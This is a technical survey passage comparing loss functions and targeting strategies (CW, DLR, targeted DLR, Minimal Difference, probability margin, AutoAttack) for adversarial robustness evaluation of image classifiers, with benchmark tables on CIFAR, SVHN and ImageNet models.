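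For a linear classifier, MultiTargeted provably finds the best attack if it makes at least one run for each wrong class. Each difference $z_t - z_y$ is linear, so gradient steps reach its maximum, and the largest of these maxima is the maximum of the CW loss. Gradient steps on the CW loss itself may end at a lower peak, because the largest of several linear functions can have peaks at more than one corner of the allowed set. The proof does not extend to deep networks, and one can construct cases where ordinary PGD does better.

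### Targeted DLR and AutoAttack

Croce and Hein made the same change to DLR. For a target class t, their loss is

$$\text{Targeted-DLR}(x,y,t) = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}$$

With logits of (4, 2, 1, 0), the true class first and the third as the target, the targeted DLR loss is −3/3.5, or about −0.86. The attack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits at the original image, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes. It was compared with APGD on the untargeted DLR loss for 36 CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, six of them under a Euclidean budget. The targeted attack gave a lower robust accuracy on 35 of the 36. The figures below are robust accuracies in per cent for some of the models with an L-infinity budget.

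| Model | Untargeted DLR | Targeted DLR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon et al., CIFAR-10 | 60.64 | 59.54 | −1.10 |
| Ding et al., CIFAR-10 | 50.26 | 41.74 | −8.52 |
| Kim and Wang, CIFAR-10 | 48.41 | 35.93 | −12.48 |
| Xiao et al., CIFAR-10 | 31.27 | 32.34 | +1.07 |
| Rice et al., CIFAR-100 | 20.25 | 18.98 | −1.27 |
| Engstrom et al., ImageNet | 32.0 | 27.7 | −4.3 |
| Jang et al., MNIST | 92.15 | 93.56 | +1.41 |

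The only exception among the 36 is Xiao and colleagues' k-winners-take-all network, whose gradients are unreliable for any target. The large gain on Ding and colleagues' model is consistent with the success of conjugate directions on that model, since both methods make the attack try other classes.

Across the 30 L-infinity models for CIFAR and ImageNet, the median gain is about 2.8 points. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the targeted attack used nine runs and the untargeted one five, but the extra runs alone are unlikely to have lowered robust accuracy by 8 or 12 points. On the seven most robust CIFAR-10 models, the gain is also large compared with the effect of changing the loss. Untargeted CW beat untargeted DLR on those models by 0.64 points on average, and targeted DLR beat untargeted CW by 2.2.

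MNIST was different. Targeted DLR was weaker than untargeted DLR on six of the nine models, stronger on two and equal on one. Croce and Hein accepted this weakness because Square Attack did better than either version on that dataset. They therefore put the targeted form into AutoAttack, which has four parts:

- APGD on untargeted cross-entropy, in one run of 100 steps.
- APGD on targeted DLR, with 100 steps for each of nine target classes.
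- A targeted version of FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), also with nine target classes, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries per image.

The cross-entropy attack stays untargeted because the untargeted form is widely used and did best on defences with a random component. For FAB, the targeted form also saves computation, because the untargeted form needs the gradient of every logit at each step, which is impractical with 1,000 classes.

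Targeted DLR was also the most dependable of the four attacks. On its worst model, it was less than 12 points behind the best of the others, while FAB was 59 points behind on its own worst model, Square Attack 70 and cross-entropy 89. These figures are stronger evidence for using several targets than for using DLR, because Croce and Hein did not run a targeted version of CW.

### Targeted CW against targeted DLR

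Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) made the missing comparison in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*. They attacked CIFAR-10 images with 20 steps of PGD on the plain difference $z_t - z_y$, then on six rescaled versions of it. The table gives four of the six. The last two columns count the images on which only one of the two attacks succeeded.

| Rescaling of the targeted margin | Images fooled, of 10,000 | Fooled by this version only | Fooled by the plain margin only |
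|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,219 | – | – |
| Softmax | 5,172 | 4 | 51 |
| Gap between largest and smallest logit | 5,121 | 3 | 101 |
| Targeted DLR | 5,078 | 2 | 143 |
| Sigmoid | 4,820 | 1 | 400 |

The plain margin, the targeted counterpart of the CW loss, fooled the network on 141 more images than targeted DLR did. If the two were equally strong, the standard error of this difference would be about 12 images, so chance cannot explain the gap. DLR's rescaling seems to have weakened the attack on this network, with almost no benefit.

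The result may not hold for better optimisers. PGD with 20 steps has no adaptive step size, and DLR often does worse with small fixed steps than with the large early steps of APGD. Xie and colleagues ran both losses with nine targets and 100 APGD steps per target, and added each attack to another strong attack on ten CIFAR-10 models. The combined robust accuracy was lower with DLR on four models, lower with CW on two and equal on four, and the difference was never more than 0.05 points. Combining attacks hides some differences between the losses, but the choice between CW and DLR evidently matters little once a good optimiser has targeted every incorrect class.

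Gao and colleagues also measured how much the choice of target affects attack success. Using PGD-20 on four datasets, they compared cross-entropy, the untargeted CW loss and the plain margin with a separate run for each target. The figures are success rates in per cent, so a higher figure means a stronger attack.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 48.27 | 73.60 | 41.89 | 78.78 |
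| CW | 49.13 | 74.55 | 45.08 | 81.19 |
| Margin for each target | 51.36 | 76.52 | 47.56 | 82.97 |

SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. Using separate targets raises CW's success rate by 1.8 to 2.5 points, but it also multiplies the number of steps, so this table alone doesn't show that it uses computation more efficiently.

The full Minimum-Margin attack gives better evidence. It ranks the wrong classes by their probability at the original image, attacks the top few in order and stops at the first success. It uses APGD's step-size rule and, with three targets and 20 steps for each, takes at most 60 steps. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, it left 46.69% robust accuracy, while APGD with untargeted DLR left 48.85% after 100 steps. AutoAttack left 46.43%, and Gao and colleagues report that their attack took about 3%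 of AutoAttack's time. In this comparison, short runs at several classes therefore fooled the model on more images than one long run at whichever wrong class was ahead.

Three targets are enough for most images. On CIFAR-100, attacking three targets succeeded 99.49% as often as attacking all 99 wrong classes and took about 3% of the time. The easiest wrong class to reach is often not the runner-up, but it usually ranks just below it.

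### The Minimal Difference loss

A targeted attack has a further problem if the target class must end up with the highest logit. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, describe a CIFAR-10 image on which APGD with the targeted CW loss failed because two other classes kept alternating as the class with the highest logit. Each time the attack lowered the logit of one, the logit of the other rose. Such alternation was common. When they attacked the model of Ding and colleagues with various budgets, for 226 of 512 images there was at least one budget at which the predicted label changed to the same class at least ten times.

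Their Minimal Difference loss lowers all the classes above the target at the same time. The attacker minimises

$$\sum_i \max(z_i + \delta - z_t,\; 0)$$

where δ is a tiny number, $10^{-15}$, that prevents a tie from counting as success. Suppose that the target's logit is 1 and the others are 3, 2.9 and 0. The CW loss lowers only the class at 3. The Minimal Difference loss lowers the classes at 3 and 2.9 and ignores the one at 0, which is already below the target.

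In attacks on a single chosen class with a budget of 16/255, APGD found on average 0.6% to 4.5% more adversarial images (in relative terms) with this loss than with the best of cross-entropy, CW and DLR on seven CIFAR-10 models. Among the three older losses, CW did best on six of the seven CIFAR-10 models and on ImageNet.

The idea does not help an untargeted attack, because only the true class has to fall below another class, so the sum would have a single term. Lin and colleagues' untargeted loss is CW with a cut-off once the attack succeeds. They used it in an attack that replaces PGD's clipping with a penalty on pixel values outside the budget. On CIFAR-10, this attack beat APGD with CW in 28 of 35 sets of attempts at a budget of 4/255, 31 at 8/255 and all 35 at 16/255. APGD with CW was the next best attack on average, ahead of APGD with DLR.

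Lin and colleagues also counted the images on which only one of the two losses succeeded. In targeted attacks on the model of Ding and colleagues at 16/255, CW alone succeeded on an average of 414 images in 10,000 and DLR alone on 317, a net lead of 97 for CW. In Gao and colleagues' test, by contrast, DLR succeeded on only two images that the plain margin missed. Different random starts may explain some of the non-overlap in Lin and colleagues' figures, since they found that each new start produced a slightly different set of successes even with the same loss.

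### Starting with a different loss

Running every target takes many more steps than a single untargeted run. Al-Najjar and Jelasity tried to get the same benefit from one untargeted run by changing the loss near the start. Their Variant A of APGD uses cross-entropy for initialisation and untargeted DLR afterwards. Initialisation computes only one gradient, averaged over several passes if the network is random, so cross-entropy seems to set the direction of only the first step. But APGD's initial step size is 2ε, so that step can move each pixel value to the edge of its allowed range.

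Variant A+ adds a few more steps before the ordinary DLR attack begins. Each step maximises the negative of the targeted DLR loss for the class currently ranked tenth, which on CIFAR-10 is the least likely class. This pushes the image away from that class. It also favours a higher logit for the true class, the opposite of what the attack eventually needs, so any benefit must come from the starting point these steps give the ordinary attack.

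To decide when this stage ends, let $s_k$ be the share of images in the batch whose tenth-ranked class is the same at step $k$ as at the previous step. The stage ends the first time $s_k$ rises by more than the average size of its earlier changes. Al-Najjar and Jelasity then use that number of steps for every later batch.

The results below are for a CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28-10 by Wang and colleagues (2023), with one run of 100 steps for each untargeted attack.

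| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 70.28 | 272.4 |
| APGD, DLR start, then cross-entropy (Variant B) | 69.55 | 274.4 |
| APGD, DLR | 68.23 | 276.0 |
| APGD, cross-entropy start, then DLR (Variant A) | 67.67 | 275.7 |
| Variant A+ | 67.44 | 275.3 |
| APGD, multi-target DLR | 67.29 | 1,938.4 |

Variant A+ achieves most of the multi-target attack's gain in about a seventh of the time. Both variants beat plain DLR on all 12 networks tested, nine of them under an L-infinity budget. On those nine, robust accuracy under A+ was 0.43 to 1.49 points lower than under DLR and 0.01 to 0.70 points higher than under the multi-target attack.

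Al-Najjar and Jelasity conclude that cross-entropy is better for the start of the attack and DLR for the rest. But variant B, which starts with DLR and continues with cross-entropy, beat plain cross-entropy on all eight networks where they ran both. If cross-entropy were simply the better loss to start with, replacing it with DLR should have weakened the attack. Part of the benefit may come from starting with a loss that differs from the main one.

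Another cause is possible in Variant A. APGD returns to the image with the highest loss so far whenever it halves the step size. Cross-entropy is always positive, while DLR is never positive until the label changes. If the code compares the initial cross-entropy value directly with later DLR values, the starting image will still have the highest recorded loss, and the attack will repeatedly return to it. The paper does not explain how the algorithm handles this. This problem could not explain the gain from Variant B, where the first cross-entropy value would replace the initial DLR value as the highest loss.

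The study did not test CW, so it does not show that DLR is the better loss to use after a cross-entropy start. Its results also matter little to someone who already runs the multi-target attack, because adding A+ instead of plain DLR to that attack changed the combined robust accuracy by at most 0.08 points on the nine L-infinity networks.

Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, switch between losses during a single run of PGD. They reason that cross-entropy, CW and DLR each fail on different models, so a run that uses more than one depends less on any of them. With 100 steps and no restarts, alternating gave a stronger attack than the single losses on all 25 L-infinity models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The alternating attack also passed through images farther apart than a single-loss attack did, and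 it worked better than two other ways of combining losses.

*MOS-Attack* (2025) treats the losses as separate objectives and optimises them together over a set of attacked images. The full version uses eight losses. A smaller version uses three that were found to work well together, which leaves more computation for each.

Another option is to spread out the starting points. Antoniou and colleagues describe a method by Tashiro and colleagues (2020), who noticed that random changes to the pixels often produce nearly identical logits, so restarts from such points tend to end in the same place. The method uses the first few steps to move the logits in a random direction, so that each run begins with different ones. In the two-pixel example, this would more often put the third class ahead of the second.

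### The probability margin loss

Xie and colleagues changed the loss itself. Their probability margin is the CW loss computed after the softmax:

$$\mathrm{PM}(x,y) = p_{\max} - p_y$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the largest probability of any wrong class. Its gradient is

$$\nabla \mathrm{PM} = p_y\,\nabla(-\log p_y) + p_{\max}\,\nabla(\log p_{\max})$$

The first term of the probability margin's gradient contains the gradient of untargeted cross-entropy, and the second contains the gradient of targeted cross-entropy, with the runner-up class as the target. CW adds the same two gradients with equal weights, while in the probability margin the weights depend on how confident the classifier is. If the true class has probability 0.90 and the runner-up 0.05, the untargeted gradient gets 18 times the weight of the targeted one. At the decision boundary the two probabilities are equal, so the probability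 margin's gradient points in the same direction as CW's.

This shift helps in the two-pixel example. At the original image, the gradient of untargeted cross-entropy is about −0.174 at each pixel, and the gradient of the targeted term is +0.274. CW adds them and gets +0.1, which leads to the wrong corner. The probability margin weights the two gradients before adding them, and gets 0.588 × (−0.174) + 0.216 × 0.274, or about −0.043, which leads to the right corner. From random starting points, the probability margin would succeed about 96% of the time instead of 43%.

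CW beat DLR under PGD on 28 of the 29 RobustBench models, and the probability margin beat both losses on all 29. The table gives average robust accuracies in per cent, including results for two stronger attacks and AutoAttack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, DLR | 68.64 | 38.36 | 56.25 |
| PGD, CW | 68.58 | 38.21 | 55.63 |
| PGD, probability margin | 68.26 | 37.74 | 54.28 |
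| PGD, alternating losses | 67.65 | 37.14 | 53.85 |
| Probability Margin Attack | 67.48 | 36.98 | 53.66 |
| AutoAttack | 67.40 | 36.82 | 53.54 |

The probability margin's lead over CW grows from 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 to 1.35 on ImageNet. This may be because more classes give the softmax more alternatives to the runner-up. Gao and colleagues found the opposite order in their targeted test, where the softmax version fooled the classifier on 47 fewer images than the plain margin. Keeping other classes available as alternatives is no longer an advantage when each run has a fixed target.

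The softmax also reintroduces the risk of a vanishing gradient. On a classifier with huge logit gaps, such as the CIFAR-10 model of Atzmon and colleagues, the probability margin's gradient would round to zero, as cross-entropy's does. The 29 models come from the top of a leaderboard and probably include no such classifier, so the results do not show that the new loss can safely replace CW against an unknown defence.

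The Probability Margin Attack in the table combines this loss with the two stages of the Margin Decomposition attack. For about the first quarter of its 100 steps, it maximises $-p_y$ alone. The gradient of $-p_y$ is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y$, which is positive and so leaves the signs unchanged. The attack therefore starts with ordinary cross-entropy steps and then switches to a margin in a single run, much as Al-Najjar and Jelasity's hybrid does. It also raises the step size back to 2ε at the switch, so the cross-entropy start may not fully explain the attack's lead over plain PGD.

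Xie and colleagues tested whether restarts helped when the total was fixed at 100 steps. On all six models, one run of 100 steps did better than two runs of 50 or five of 20. On one CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 67.72% with one run, 67.80% with two and 68.18% with five. On these models, a better start within one long run helped more than several short runs.

### How the gains compare with the gap between CW and DLR

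Xie and colleagues' sample also includes the WideResNet-28-10 that Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked, so most of these attacks can be compared on the same model. Each attack runs for 100 steps, except the multi-target attack, which runs for 900.

| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, CW | 68.18 | Xie and colleagues |
| APGD, DLR | 68.17 | Xie and colleagues |
| APGD, probability margin | 68.00 | Xie and colleagues |
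| APGD, cross-entropy start, then DLR | 67.67 | Al-Najjar and Jelasity |
| PGD, alternating losses | 67.46 | Xie and colleagues |
| Variant A+ | 67.44 | Al-Najjar and Jelasity |
| Probability Margin Attack | 67.33 | Xie and colleagues |
| APGD, multi-target DLR | 67.29 | Al-Najjar and Jelasity |

CW and DLR differ by one image in 10,000, while the better untargeted attacks fool 70 to 85 more images than either. The exact order below 67.5% means little, because the two studies' results for APGD with DLR differ by 0.06 points. On the CIFAR models in general, changing the course of the attack gains roughly ten times as much as choosing between CW and DLR. The ratio is smaller on ImageNet, where CW leads DLR by 0.6 points and the Probability Margin Attack leads CW by 2.0.

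On three of the five CIFAR-10 defences where DLR had its largest leads over CW in Croce and Hein's evaluation, switching from CW to DLR lowered robust accuracy more than adding targets did. Across all five, untargeted DLR brought robust accuracy 2.6 to 27.2 points lower than CW did, and targeted DLR lowered it by a further 6.7 to 12.5 points.
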